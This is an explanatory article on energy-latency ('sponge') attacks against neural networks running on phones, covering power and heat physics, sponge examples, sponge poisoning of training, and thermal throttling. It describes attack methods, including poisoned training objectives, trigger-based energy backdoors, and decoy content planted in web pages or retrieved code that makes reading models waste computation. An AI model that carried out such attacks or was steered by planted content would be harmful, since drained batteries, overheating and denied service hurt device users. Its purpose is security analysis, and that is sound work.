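# Energy and heat attacks on neural networks running on phones

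## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

An energy-latency attack makes a neural network use more energy or time to produce each answer. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. A network under attack may still label every photograph correctly while draining the battery of the device it runs on. Researchers also use the terms "sponge attack", "slowdown attack" and "latency attack", which overlap in meaning.

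Most of this research concerns servers and desktop machines. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that run on phones, calls energy-latency attacks on phones "largely underexplored" and lists only one work. Papers on the subject argue that these attacks can do more than drain a phone's battery, because drawing a lot of power also heats the phone.

### The wording of the claim

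The argument comes from a short background passage in *Sponge Examples* (2020), which introduced sponge examples, inputs crafted to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. In the 2021 revision, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues write that higher energy consumption raises the temperature of hardware, which in turn raises its failure rate. They say a rise of 15 °C doubles the failure rate of components, a figure they take from a paper about disk drives. They add that modern hardware slows itself down to avoid overheating. This may save power in the short term, but "the overall energy consumption increases", which leads to "nonlinear dependencies between energy and latency".

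In the first version, of June 2020, Shumailov and colleagues argued more simply that slowed-down tasks run longer and so use more energy. They cited no source for this and did not mention non-linearity.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeat the passage for phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, with two changes. They replace the doubling with "a sharp increase" that 15 °C can "sometimes" cause. They also write "power" instead of "energy", claiming that overall power consumption tends to increase and that latency depends non-linearly on power consumption. The claim that power consumption increases is hard to take literally, since a chip slows down to draw less power. It makes sense if "power consumption" means energy, as it often does in everyday speech.

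Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker can raise the energy that a network uses.
2. Higher power raises the temperature of the device.
3. A higher temperature raises the failure rate of its components, and 15 °C is enough to double it.
4. Heat also triggers thermal throttling, the automatic slowing of a chip when the device can no longer shed its heat fast enough.
5. Throttling lowers the power for a while but raises the total energy of the task.
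6. Latency therefore depends non-linearly on power: an extra watt does not always change the waiting time by the same amount.

The argument splits after premise 2. Premise 3 leads to broken components, while premises 4 and 5 lead to slow answers and wasted energy. The second line of argument would be unaffected if the 15 °C figure were wrong.

### Power, energy and latency

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy per inference is the joules the device uses to produce one answer, which equals average power multiplied by the time taken. Latency is the time from giving a model an input to getting its output.

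Suppose a phone does the same job in two ways. In run A it draws 3 watts for 20 seconds, and in run B it draws 6 watts for 10 seconds. Both drain the battery by 60 joules, roughly a thousandth of what a typical phone battery holds. But run B gives off heat twice as fast and keeps the user waiting half as long.

Now suppose an attacker stretches run A to 40 seconds while the power stays at 3 watts. The energy doubles to 120 joules. This matters for the step from premise 1 to premise 2, because premise 1 is about energy and premise 2 is about power. An attack that only lengthens the work can still warm a phone by keeping it busy when it would otherwise be idle, but it cannot heat the phone past the temperature that a steady 3 watts would produce.

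Real attacks differ in how much they raise power and how much they lengthen running time. In one English-to-German translation test on a desktop graphics processor, Shumailov and colleagues raised the energy per input by a factor of 27.8 and the time by a factor of 24.2. Average power is energy divided by time, so it rose by only about 15%. In a test where a model judged whether sentences were grammatical, their longest inputs raised the energy by a factor of just 2.06, but the time rose by only 27%, so average power rose by about 62%.

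Average power multiplied by time gives the energy used over a whole run. When power varies during the run, the energy is the power added up over time, E = ∫ P(t) dt. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on phones, starts from this definition and reaches a weaker form of premise 5, that the delays throttling causes "can" raise the total energy drain, especially in long sessions.

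### Where the power goes

Inference means running a trained network on a new input. On a phone, according to Huang and colleagues, an app first converts the input, such as a photograph, into an array of numbers in the shape the model requires. Software called the runtime then loads the model and sends its operations to hardware on the system-on-chip (SoC), the single chip that holds the phone's processor cores, graphics unit and neural accelerator. The runtime determines which of these components run the model, so the same model can draw different amounts of power on different phones.

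Shumailov and colleagues split the energy of a computation into two parts:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

Here E is the energy in joules and t is the time in seconds. P_static is static power, which the circuits draw even when idle because a small current leaks through transistors that are switched off. P_dynamic is dynamic power, which charges and discharges the circuits as they switch. It depends on the activity factor α, roughly the share of the circuitry that is switching; the capacitance C, the charge the circuits store per volt; the supply voltage V; and the clock frequency f, the number of cycles per second. Dynamic power is proportional to V², so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts dynamic power by 19% at the same clock speed.

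An attacker who can only choose inputs cannot directly control V or C. According to Shumailov and colleagues, such an attacker can still influence α, t, f and the temperature T. Their attacks act on α and t by making the network do more operations and fetch more data from memory. Frequency and temperature change only indirectly, as the hardware reacts. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also exploit these two by forcing a device to heat up or throttle, but call such attacks "beyond the scope" of their work.

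Temperature does not appear in the two lines above because it hides inside the static power. The expression that Shumailov and colleagues use for it is

P_static = Σ I_s × (e^(qV_d/kT) − 1) × V_core

with I_s the reverse saturation current of a transistor junction, V_d the voltage across it, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and V_core the supply voltage (the V of the previous equation). Leakage grows as a chip warms, although the formula seems to show the opposite, since the exponential shrinks when T rises. The explanation is that I_s is not a constant: it climbs steeply with temperature and outweighs the exponential.

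*Energy Calculus* (2026) puts the growth in static power at 0.5 to 1% per degree for current datacenter graphics processors, so a chip that warms by 20 to 30 °C draws 10 to 30% more static power. The rate may differ for phone chips, but their static power also rises with temperature. A hot chip therefore uses somewhat more energy than a cool one for the same computation, and the extra energy becomes more heat.

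The equation also makes premise 5 more exact. Throttling lowers f, and usually V with it, so power falls and t grows. Total energy rises only if t grows by a larger factor than total power shrinks.

### Availability as a security goal

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read protected information, which for a model on a phone includes its learned parameters. Integrity means that nobody can tamper with the model, its inputs or its outputs. For availability, Shumailov and colleagues quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition in conference slides on their attack: "Ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information." Huang and colleagues describe this for models on phones as acceptable latency, energy consumption and memory use, and stable execution.

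Researchers studied the integrity and confidentiality of neural networks for a decade before sponge examples brought in the third goal, availability, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025). The older kind of availability attack floods a server, such as a website's, with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an energy-latency attack can work with one ordinary-looking input that triggers a disproportionate amount of computation. Limits on the number or size of requests do not stop it, and a monitor that checks only whether the answers are correct may not detect it.

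Because the definition says "timely", a slowdown counts as a loss of availability only if the answer arrives later than it is needed. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the slack, which is the deadline minus the time the answer arrives. If a camera app has 33 milliseconds for each frame, an attack that doubles the model's latency from 12 to 24 milliseconds causes no missed deadlines, but one that doubles it from 25 to 50 makes the app miss the deadline on every frame.

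### Four different harms

Papers on these attacks tend to group several kinds of damage together. Wang and colleagues mention high energy consumption, overheating, excessive latency and failed decisions in a single sentence of their introduction, and soon add overheated sensors in self-driving cars. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list energy bills, service fees, poorer user experience and drained phone batteries. On a phone, it helps to separate four harms, because each depends on a different quantity.

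A battery runs out once its energy is used, whether quickly or slowly, and recharging it undoes the harm. This is the harm that Wang and colleagues measured most directly, but their result is not always reported accurately. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, gives the battery consumption under their attack as 14 to 21%. Those numbers match the lowest and highest battery use of any run in Wang and colleagues' tables, and the 14% run was of a clean, unattacked model.

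A late answer depends on latency and on the deadline. It can happen on a cool phone with a full battery.

How hot a phone gets depends on how much power it draws over minutes and how fast it can lose heat. Phones have no fan, and *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) notes that their chips must keep to strict power budgets so that the surface does not get too hot to touch. Heat is a nuisance to the user until the phone cools, even when nothing slows down or fails. *EnerInfer* (2026), a system for running language models on phones, therefore treats heat separately. Its controller switches between a mode that saves energy and one that keeps the shell comfortable for longer.

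The failure rate is the share of working devices that fail permanently per unit of time, measured across a population of phones over months or years. Doubling it could mean going from 1 phone in 100 per year to 2 in 100, or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so a factor alone does not show how many phones will break. Software crashes are a loss of availability and do not count towards this rate. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes crashed the drivers of their graphics processor, but they do not report any permanent hardware failures.

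### What the two papers measured and what they cited

| Step | Shumailov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack raises energy | Measured on a server processor and a desktop graphics processor; estimated in a chip simulator | Measured on phones with two different chips |
| 2. Power raises temperature | Observed on the graphics processor, without temperature readings | Stated |
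| 3. Temperature raises failure rate | Cited | Cited, same source |
| 4. Heat triggers throttling | Observed on the graphics processor | Assumed for one test phone; power readings fit |
| 5. Throttling raises total energy | Cited; also observed on the graphics processor, without figures | Cited, same source |
| 6. Latency is non-linear in power | Inferred | Inferred |

Premise 1 has the most direct support on phones. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training so that the finished model uses more energy on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues used this method on two small image classifiers, which they ran continuously on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip and one with the older Snapdragon 845. For one of the classifiers, a clean run on the newer chip used 16% of the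 battery, and the poisoned run that drained the most used 21%. On the older chip, the figures were 16% and 19%.

The direct observations of heat come from a desktop graphics processor with a power limit of 250 watts, far more than a phone can draw. Shumailov and colleagues report that their attacks sometimes drove it past its throttling point of 84 °C, and that it repeatedly heated and cooled in all their tasks. They say in a footnote that throttling caused a net increase in energy use, because the longer running time outweighed the lower frequency and voltage. For the general claim, they cite a paper about processor power management, *Energy Aware Race to Halt*, which Wang and colleagues also cite.

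Wang and colleagues publish times, currents, voltages and battery levels, but no temperatures. They expected the newer phone to throttle whatever they did, so they recorded the first ten rounds of each test separately from the rest. Multiplying their average current by their average voltage gives a power draw of about 9.3 watts in those first rounds and about 6.3 watts afterwards. These readings come from the clean model, so they describe a phone that was busy but not under attack.

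Neither group observed a component wearing out. Premise 3 rests entirely on the disk-drive paper. As for the conclusion, Shumailov and colleagues plotted power and latency side by side during an attack on their graphics processor, but neither paper plots one against the other for a phone.

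## How an attacker makes a neural network use more energy

An attacker can make a network use more energy by making it perform more steps or by making each step do more work. Shumailov and colleagues describe both options in an appendix. They call unnecessary passes through a compute-heavy part of the network a "temporal" opportunity, and the conversion of sparse operations into dense ones a "spatial" opportunity. The difference matters for heat because extra steps mostly lengthen the run, while denser steps can raise the power drawn during it, depending on the chip.

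### More steps

Language models give an attacker the most scope to increase energy use. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token they generate takes another pass through the network. The model stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit set by the developer. An attacker can therefore make the input split into more tokens or delay the end of the output.

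Shumailov and colleagues use the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" to show how the choice of input can increase a model's work. The software that prepares text for the model splits the word into four familiar fragments, called tokens. A single typing error raises the count to seven. A string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16 tokens, so the model has four times as many to process as with the original word.

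An attacker can add far more work by delaying the end of the output. NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translation models, changes as little as one character in the input so that the model keeps generating text. Gu and colleagues report that it increased latency on an ordinary processor by 85 to 3,153% and energy by 86 to 3,052%. The two ranges nearly match, which suggests that average power hardly changed. The increases were this large largely because models are allowed to produce long outputs. The developers of 1,370 out of 1,455 public translation models had set the limit at 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs.

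Image models can also have a variable number of steps. Some classifiers have early exits, points where the network stops computing if the confidence of its prediction is already high. DeepSloth, an attack from 2021, alters images to keep that confidence low, and it removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits. In its strongest form it also cut accuracy by 75 to 99%, which a user would notice. Object detectors, which find and label things in a picture, generate many candidate boxes and then compare them to discard duplicates. An attacker can make the detector generate many extra boxes that match no real object, and in common implementations the work of comparing boxes grows roughly with the square of their number.

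The extra steps sometimes run on a server instead of the phone, because developers can put a model's early layers on the device and its later ones on a server. In one such arrangement, DeepSloth made the phone send at least 96% of inputs to the server, which makes the user wait longer.

The best evidence on power comes from a study that did not involve an attack. In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots. They asked the one-billion-parameter model either to describe a photograph or to name its main object in one word. The descriptions averaged 398 tokens and the short answers three, but average power was nearly the same, at 14.6 watts for the descriptions and 14.8 watts for the short answers.

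Energy, in contrast, differed by a factor of up to 4.1 between images of the same resolution, because crowded scenes led to longer descriptions. Zhan and colleagues locked the clock speeds of both machines, so their result excludes the speed changes a phone would make by itself. It still supports the view that an attacker using the extra-steps route controls how long the processor works but has little influence on how hard it works.

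An attack can increase energy use even as average power falls. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack that hides triggers in code that a programming assistant looks up, so that the assistant writes needlessly long programs. Gu and colleagues report 85% more latency and 49% more energy. If both figures describe the same runs, average power fell by about a fifth. However, the measurements cover only a server's graphics processors.

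### Fewer zeros

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Many image networks apply a function named ReLU to these numbers, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save energy by leaving out such multiplications, which is called zero-skipping. Some chips also compress runs of zeros before sending data to memory, which can save more energy than skipping the multiplications. Shumailov and colleagues' chip simulator assigns 3.7 picojoules to a multiplication and 1,950 picojoules to fetching one number from main memory.

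Phone chips use the shortcut too. Wang and colleagues cite the neural accelerator in Samsung's Exynos 9820. It ran at 2.1 trillion operations per second on a network with no zeros among its weights, the fixed numbers a network learns in training, and at 6.9 trillion on one with 75% zeros. Its efficiency rose from 3.6 to 11.5 trillion operations per joule. Sponge attacks instead remove zeros from the activations, which change with every input, but the same principle applies.

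Removing zeros undoes the saving, either by raising power or by lengthening the run, depending on the chip's design. If the chip idles a multiplier for one clock cycle at each zero, the run takes equally long with or without zeros, and fewer zeros mean higher power. If the chip skips to the next non-zero number, fewer zeros mean a longer run. The Exynos figures fit the second design. Speed rose by a factor of 3.3 and efficiency by a factor of 3.2. Power equals speed divided by efficiency, so it would have changed by only about 3%, assuming both pairs of figures come from the same clock speed and voltage. This small change is a reason to be cautious about assuming that denser computation always makes a chip run hotter.

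An attack that increases density is also limited by the number of zeros it can remove. In the simulator, MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, uses 82.1% as much energy on natural photographs as it would on a chip without shortcuts for zeros. Eliminating every zero could therefore increase its energy use by at most 22%.

Attacks that reduce the number of zeros in a network's calculations work only on hardware that skips zeros. Gu and colleagues note that the standard software for graphics processors generally does not skip arbitrary zeros. These attacks are also less suited to large language models, which tend to use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU and Swish. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), these functions do not force values to be exactly zero. An attacker who wants a language model to use more energy will usually do better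 by making it write more.

### How each route heats a phone

An attack that raises the chip's power draw makes it give off more heat each second it runs. An attack that only adds computation steps warms the phone by keeping the chip busy when it would otherwise be idle, so the extra heat depends on how much idle time there was.

Suppose a camera app processes ten frames per second. Each frame takes 40 milliseconds at 4 watts, and the phone draws 1 watt while it waits for the next one, so it averages 2.2 watts. If an attacker stretches the work to 80 milliseconds per frame, the average rises to 3.4 watts, although the phone never draws more than 4 watts. At 100 milliseconds per frame, the phone has no idle time left and averages 4 watts. Lengthening the work further makes the app drop frames or fall behind but doesn't raise the average.

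A chatbot on a phone has more idle time that an attack can fill, because it normally runs only when the user asks a question. At ten tokens per second, a 200-token answer keeps the chip busy for 20 seconds, and a 10,000-token answer keeps it busy for almost 17 minutes. Forcing the model to take extra steps can therefore heat the phone a good deal, if nothing cuts the answer short.

### Sponge examples

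Energy attacks on other systems came before those on neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues cite earlier work on draining phone batteries and overloading data centres. Some data centre operators promise customers more power than they can supply to everyone at once, so malicious customers can overload the system by triggering power spikes on many machines at the same time. Other researchers had used the energy management of mobile devices to cause computing errors.

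Sponge examples are inputs that make a neural network use more energy or take longer to run. One way to find them is with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. The attacker starts with a pool of random sentences or images, runs the network on each and measures the time or energy it takes. The 10% with the highest measurements become parents. For text, the program joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another; for images, it mixes the pixels of two parents. It then makes small random changes and repeats the process. Because the search needs only these measurements, the attacker doesn't have to know anything about the inside of the model.

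An attacker who does know the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an image will help. For this case, Shumailov and colleagues used a standard optimisation method to minimise

−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l stands for the activations of layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ for their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising this expression makes the activations as large as possible. Their size is only a stand-in for the quantity that matters to the hardware, which is how many of them are not zero.

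In the 2021 paper, sponge sentences raised the energy used by a graphics processor by factors of about 26 to 31 in the three most affected translation models and one hard language-comprehension test. For an English-to-French model, the factor was only 4.3. Random characters also raised energy use, by a factor of up to 13.5 in the comprehension test, because they break into many tokens.

Sponge sentences are much less effective on models other than the one they were evolved against. Sentences evolved against one translation model increased the energy use of three others by factors of about 1.8 to 2.8 on the graphics processor. The results on other models are more relevant to an attacker who cannot take measurements on a victim's phone.

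On the simulated chip, processing the best sponge images took only 1 to 3% more energy than processing natural photographs. The simulator cannot estimate time, so it is unclear whether the increase would appear as higher power or a longer run. On a real server processor, MobileNetV2 used about 1.5% more energy on sponge images than on natural photographs, and establishing the difference took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image. In the simulator, the best attack on this network removed only about an eighth of the chip's energy savings on natural photographs.

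Later work made the image results look even weaker. According to Gu and colleagues, one team found increases of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that much simpler images, including some of a single uniform colour, produced as few zeros as the earlier sponge examples or fewer, and took a fraction of the time to make. Ordinary photographs also differ in how many zeros they produce. For one classifier, Shumailov and colleagues found that pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produced the fewest.

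Larger numbers still circulate from the first version of the paper. In June 2020, Shumailov and colleagues reported energy increases by a factor of 10 to 200 on language tasks and up to 8% on vision tasks. Much of the difference between that version and the 2021 version comes from the simulator's baseline. In a test of whether short sentences are grammatical, processing an ordinary sentence took 4.3 millijoules in the first version and the best sponge examples took 87, an increase by a factor of 20. In the 2021 version, the figures are 505 and 584 millijoules, an increase of 16%.

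In the best-known demonstration, Shumailov and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find 50-character texts that slowed Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Some text copies of the paper give the baseline as "111 ms", but this is a conversion error, and the conference slides also give 1 millisecond. The team could not measure Azure's energy use but inferred that it had risen by a similar order of magnitude. The test shows that an outsider can slow a real service with short inputs, but it has no direct bearing on heat in a phone.

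### Sponge poisoning

Crafting each sponge example takes time, and the attacker has to get it to the victim. Sponge poisoning avoids both problems by changing the model instead. The attacker might be a company that trains models for others, or a participant in federated learning, where many parties contribute updates to a shared model.

Training normally adjusts the weights of a network to minimise a loss, a number that grows when the network gives wrong answers. In the version that Wang and colleagues took over from Cinà and colleagues, the attacker subtracts a second term:

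minimise Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

L is the ordinary loss for an input x with the correct label y and weights w, summed over the training set D. E is a stand-in for energy use, summed over the portion P of the data that the attacker controls. The number λ sets how strongly the attacker favours energy use over accuracy. Because of the minus sign, training makes E as large as it can without causing too many wrong answers.

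Ideally, E would count the activations that are not zero. But a plain count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an activation leaves zero and stays flat everywhere else, so it does not tell the training process in which direction to move. The attackers use a smooth substitute:

E(x, w) = Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

The sum runs over every activation φ in every layer, and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds 0 to the sum, 0.01 adds 0.5, 0.1 adds 0.99, and 10 adds almost exactly 1. The smaller σ is, the closer the sum is to the true number of nonzero activations.

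The formula also helps explain why the model can stay accurate. Once an activation reaches 0.1, making it larger gains the attacker almost nothing. An activation of 0.1 instead of 0 makes the chip do a whole multiplication but changes the sums in the next layer only slightly, and training can adjust other weights to compensate. The ordinary loss also still penalises wrong answers on every example. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim checks the finished model's accuracy before sending it to users' phones, so the attacker needs to keep it accurate.

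According to Gu and colleagues' summary of the original results, an attacker who controlled 5 to 15% of the training updates could raise simulated energy use by up to 57% while changing accuracy by no more than three percentage points. That is a far larger increase than sponge images achieved, partly because the attacker can change the weights, and partly because zeros were saving the clean models more energy. An increase of 57% is possible only if zeros had cut a clean model's energy use by at least 36%. Cinà and colleagues say that the attack can almost completely cancel the benefit of the accelerator.

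Other versions are easier to carry out or harder to detect, but those with reported figures tend to have smaller effects. SkipSponge edits the biases of an already trained model, which are the constants that each layer adds to its sums. It needs less than 1% of the training data and raises energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%. An "energy backdoor" raises energy use only for inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) poisoned models for wearable sensors and found that energy use and latency rose with the share of poisoned training data, but described the differences in energy use as marginal. Gu and colleagues say the same study found a roughly fourfold overhead, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

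### How far such attacks now reach

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues classify energy-latency attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker knows, and how much control the attacker has over training. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results, and a grey-box attacker is in between. White-box attacks are more plausible on phones than on servers because the model file sits on the device. Huang and colleagues review research on hiding or encrypting such files to stop people from extracting them.

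The survey's main table lists 25 works, of which 19 attack a model while it runs and six attack its training. Only six of the 25 try to remove zeros, and all six target image models. Most of the others add steps in some form. Either route is open at either stage:

| | While the model runs | Before the model reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Inputs that lengthen the output, block early exits or create phantom boxes | Training data or altered weights that stop a model from ending its answer |
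| Fewer zeros | Sponge images and uniform images | Sponge poisoning and edited biases |

Since 2023, the largest reported effects have come from models that write long outputs. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) altered images by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel to delay the end token until a vision-language model had written at least 10,000 tokens. Inference took over 200 times as long on DeepSeek-VL and about 400 times as long on other models. Attackers without access to the model's parameters achieve much less. VLMInferSlow, which only needs to query the model, increased output length by up to 128% and latency by up to 115%, according to Gu and colleagues.

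An attacker can increase energy use even more in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the OverThink attack, the attacker plants decoy puzzles in public content such as web pages. A model that reads the page works on the puzzles too, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and still answers the user's question correctly. An assistant on a phone that reads web pages or messages could pick up such content without the attacker touching the phone.

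Some of the models attacked are small enough to run on a phone. BitHydra flips one to four bits in a model's weights to prevent it from ending its answer, and it worked on ten language models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. But attacking a small model on a server is a different test from attacking it on a phone. NMTSloth is one attack that was tested on a mobile device, where its inputs drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal inputs.

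Huang and colleagues find that security research on phones still concentrates on image classification, and they call for work on language models that run on the device. Existing research on these models is mostly about efficiency. *Keyword Matters* (2026), for example, measured how the wording of ordinary prompts affects energy use on a Google Pixel 9a. It notes that an answer takes more energy as the prompt length, the number of output tokens and the depth of reasoning increase. Attackers have learned to inflate all three on other hardware.

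### Overheating in the sponge experiments

Shumailov and colleagues were running their graphics processor continuously when they pushed it past its throttling point and sometimes crashed its drivers. Their genetic algorithm tests every input in the pool in every round, so 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rounds require a million runs. The team warns that a large pool can itself cause throttling. The processor heated up even during an attack on an image classifier, where sponge images used barely more energy than natural ones, so steady load may explain much of the heat. The team reports no test that ran ordinary inputs at the same pace and compared temperatures, which would be needed to separate the effect of steady load from that of the sponge inputs.

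Heat also interfered with the researchers' measurements. When they compared kinds of images on the graphics processor, the standard deviation of the energy readings was over 15% and grew as the processor warmed, which made a difference of a few per cent too small to detect. For a fairer comparison, they shuffled natural, random and sponge images together and waited for the temperature to settle, which took about 30,000 images. They also warn that results vary with the hardware and even the weather. Energy and latency sometimes differed by a factor of up to 10 between two similar servers.

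The overheating was thus a side effect of experiments designed to raise energy and time, and deliberate heating remained an untested hypothesis.

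## How a phone heats up and when it slows itself down

Almost all the energy a phone draws from its battery becomes heat inside its case. Unlike a desktop computer, which uses fans to blow this heat away, a phone can lose it only through its surface, to the air and to the hand or table it touches. Its sustained power, meaning the power it can dissipate indefinitely without exceeding its temperature limit, is therefore low.

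In still air, a warm surface loses about 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A phone 15 cm long and 7.5 cm wide has about 0.026 square metres of surface, counting both faces and the edges, so it loses about a quarter of a watt per degree. If the surface is allowed to get 20 °C warmer than the room, the phone can sustain roughly 5 watts, and less if it lies on a table or warms unevenly.

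The Linux kernel documentation, in *Power allocator governor tunables*, gives typical sustainable power as 2 watts for a phone with a 4-inch screen and about 4.5 watts for a 10-inch tablet. Phones can draw much more for a short time because their materials take time to warm up, and most everyday tasks end before they do. *LLM Inference at the Edge* lists a maximum of about 10 watts for the iPhone 16 Pro and 12 watts for the Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra.

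### A simple model of the case

The simplest thermal model treats the phone as a solid block with the same temperature everywhere. The block gains heat at the rate P, the power it draws, and loses heat faster the warmer it is compared with the room:

C × dT/dt = P − (T − T_ambient) / R

T is the phone's temperature and t is time. C is the heat capacity, the number of joules it takes to warm the phone by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the phone must be warmer than the room to give off one watt. If the phone starts at room temperature and draws constant power, the solution is

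T(t) = T_ambient + P × R × (1 − e^(−t/RC))

The product RC is a time constant. The phone completes 63% of its total temperature rise after one time constant and 95% after three.

For illustration, take R = 5 degrees per watt, RC = 900 seconds, a room at 22 °C and a surface limit of 43 °C. These values imply a heat capacity of 180 joules per degree, about that of 200 grams of glass and aluminium. The case may warm by 21 °C, so the sustained power is 21 / 5 = 4.2 watts. Solving the equation for time shows how long a heavier load can run before the case reaches the limit:

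t = −RC × ln(1 − (T_limit − T_ambient) / (P × R))

| Load | Final temperature if nothing slows the phone | Time to reach 43 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 watts | 42 °C | Never |
| 6 watts | 52 °C | 18 minutes |
| 8 watts | 62 °C | 11 minutes |

The effect of an attack depends on how much power the phone is already using. Raising the power from 2 to 3 watts only makes the case 5 °C warmer. Raising it from 4 to 6 watts exceeds what the phone can sustain, so it has to slow down after 18 minutes.

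Room temperature and recent use matter too. In a room at 32 °C, the same phone can sustain only 2.2 watts. If the room is at 22 °C but earlier use has warmed the case to 34 °C, the phone reaches the limit under a 6-watt load in about 10 minutes instead of 18.

The camera app from the previous section drew 2.2 watts on average, and an attack that filled all its idle time raised the draw to 4 watts. In 22 °C air, the attack would warm the case from 33 to 42 °C without triggering the surface limit. On a 32 °C day, the case would settle at exactly 43 °C from the app alone, and the attack would push it past the limit in about 12 minutes.

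### The chip warms before the case

A phone heats unevenly. The system-on-chip is a small piece of silicon that produces much of the heat, so it warms in seconds, while the case takes minutes.

Adding a second stage to the model shows how much faster the chip heats up than the case. This stage assumes that the chip draws all the power, settles 8 °C above the case for every watt, and approaches that temperature difference with a time constant of 8 seconds. At 6 watts, the chip reaches about 70 °C within half a minute, while the case warms by only 1 °C.

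If the chip has a limit of 90 °C, it gets there after about a minute and a half at 8 watts, long before the case reaches 43 °C at 11 minutes. At 5 watts, the case reaches its limit first, after 27 minutes, with the chip at 83 °C. Short bursts of high power thus reach the chip's limit first, and long moderate loads reach the surface limit first. An attack that only fills idle time mostly pushes the phone towards the surface limit, but one that makes the chip draw more power while it works can also bring the chip to its limit.

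Heat from one part of a chip also warms the others. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, measured this on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. When they loaded only the graphics unit, the processor cores warmed by 0.86 °C for every degree that the graphics unit did. The Jetson has a fan and a heat sink, so the ratio will differ on a phone. But a phone's components also share a path for losing heat, so when a network runs on one of them, the others can warm up less before the phone slows itself down.

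Leakage current, which grows with temperature, makes all of this slightly worse. Suppose 1 of the 4 watts in the example is static power, and that it grows by 1% for each degree the case warms. The temperature rise ΔT then has to satisfy

ΔT = 5 × (3 + 1 + 0.01 × ΔT)

which gives 21.05 °C instead of 20 °C. The extra degree is just enough to bring the 4-watt phone to its limit. The chip is hotter than the case, so the real effect could be larger.

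### From sensors to clock speeds

Throttling is a feedback loop in which software reads temperatures, compares them with limits, lowers the chip's speed if necessary and reads the temperatures again. Android's loop is easier to describe than Apple's because Android runs on the Linux kernel, whose source code is public.

The loop begins with temperature sensors, which the Android Open Source Project lists for the processor, the graphics unit, the battery, the USB port and the "skin", the phone's outer surface. It calls skin temperature the most important one to track. Software can estimate this temperature instead of measuring it. For example, Chao's *thermal*, a change to the settings of one of Google's Pixel phones, adds a formula for a sensor named "VIRTUAL-SKIN". It also sets the battery's shutdown threshold to 60 °C.

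The kernel assigns each sensor to a thermal zone, and each zone has one or more trip points, which are temperatures at which the software acts. The Linux kernel documentation describes several types. At a "passive" trip point, the software can lower the frequency of the processor, graphics unit or memory bus. At an "active" one, it can turn on a fan, which phones generally lack. At a "hot" one, it notifies the driver, which manages the device. The documentation defines the "critical" type as "Hardware not reliable".

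A trip point usually comes with a small margin, called hysteresis. In a sample configuration from a copy of the Linux source hosted by Google, a processor core has a passive trip point at 90 °C, a margin of 2 °C and a speed cap of 1,000 MHz. Once the software applies the cap, it doesn't lift it until the core cools to 88 °C. Without the margin, a core hovering around 90 °C would keep switching between fast and slow.

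The part of the kernel that decides how far to slow the chip is called a governor. One of them, the power allocator, uses two trip points, a "switch on" temperature and a higher target temperature. Between the two, it calculates a power budget:

P_max = P_sustainable + 2 × P_sustainable × (T_target − T) / (T_target − T_on)

In the main part of the formula in the Linux kernel documentation, the power budget is three times the sustainable power at the switch-on temperature and falls in a straight line to the sustainable power at the target temperature. Above the target, the line is half as steep. For a phone that can sustain 2 watts, with a switch-on temperature of 65 °C and a target of 85 °C, the budget is 6 watts at 65 °C, 4 watts at 75 °C, 2 watts at 85 °C and 1 watt at 95 °C. An additional term slowly corrects for errors that persist.

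This governor therefore starts limiting power before the chip reaches its target temperature. It also needs only a rough estimate of the sustainable power, because the feedback corrects for a warm room or a chip with unusually high leakage current.

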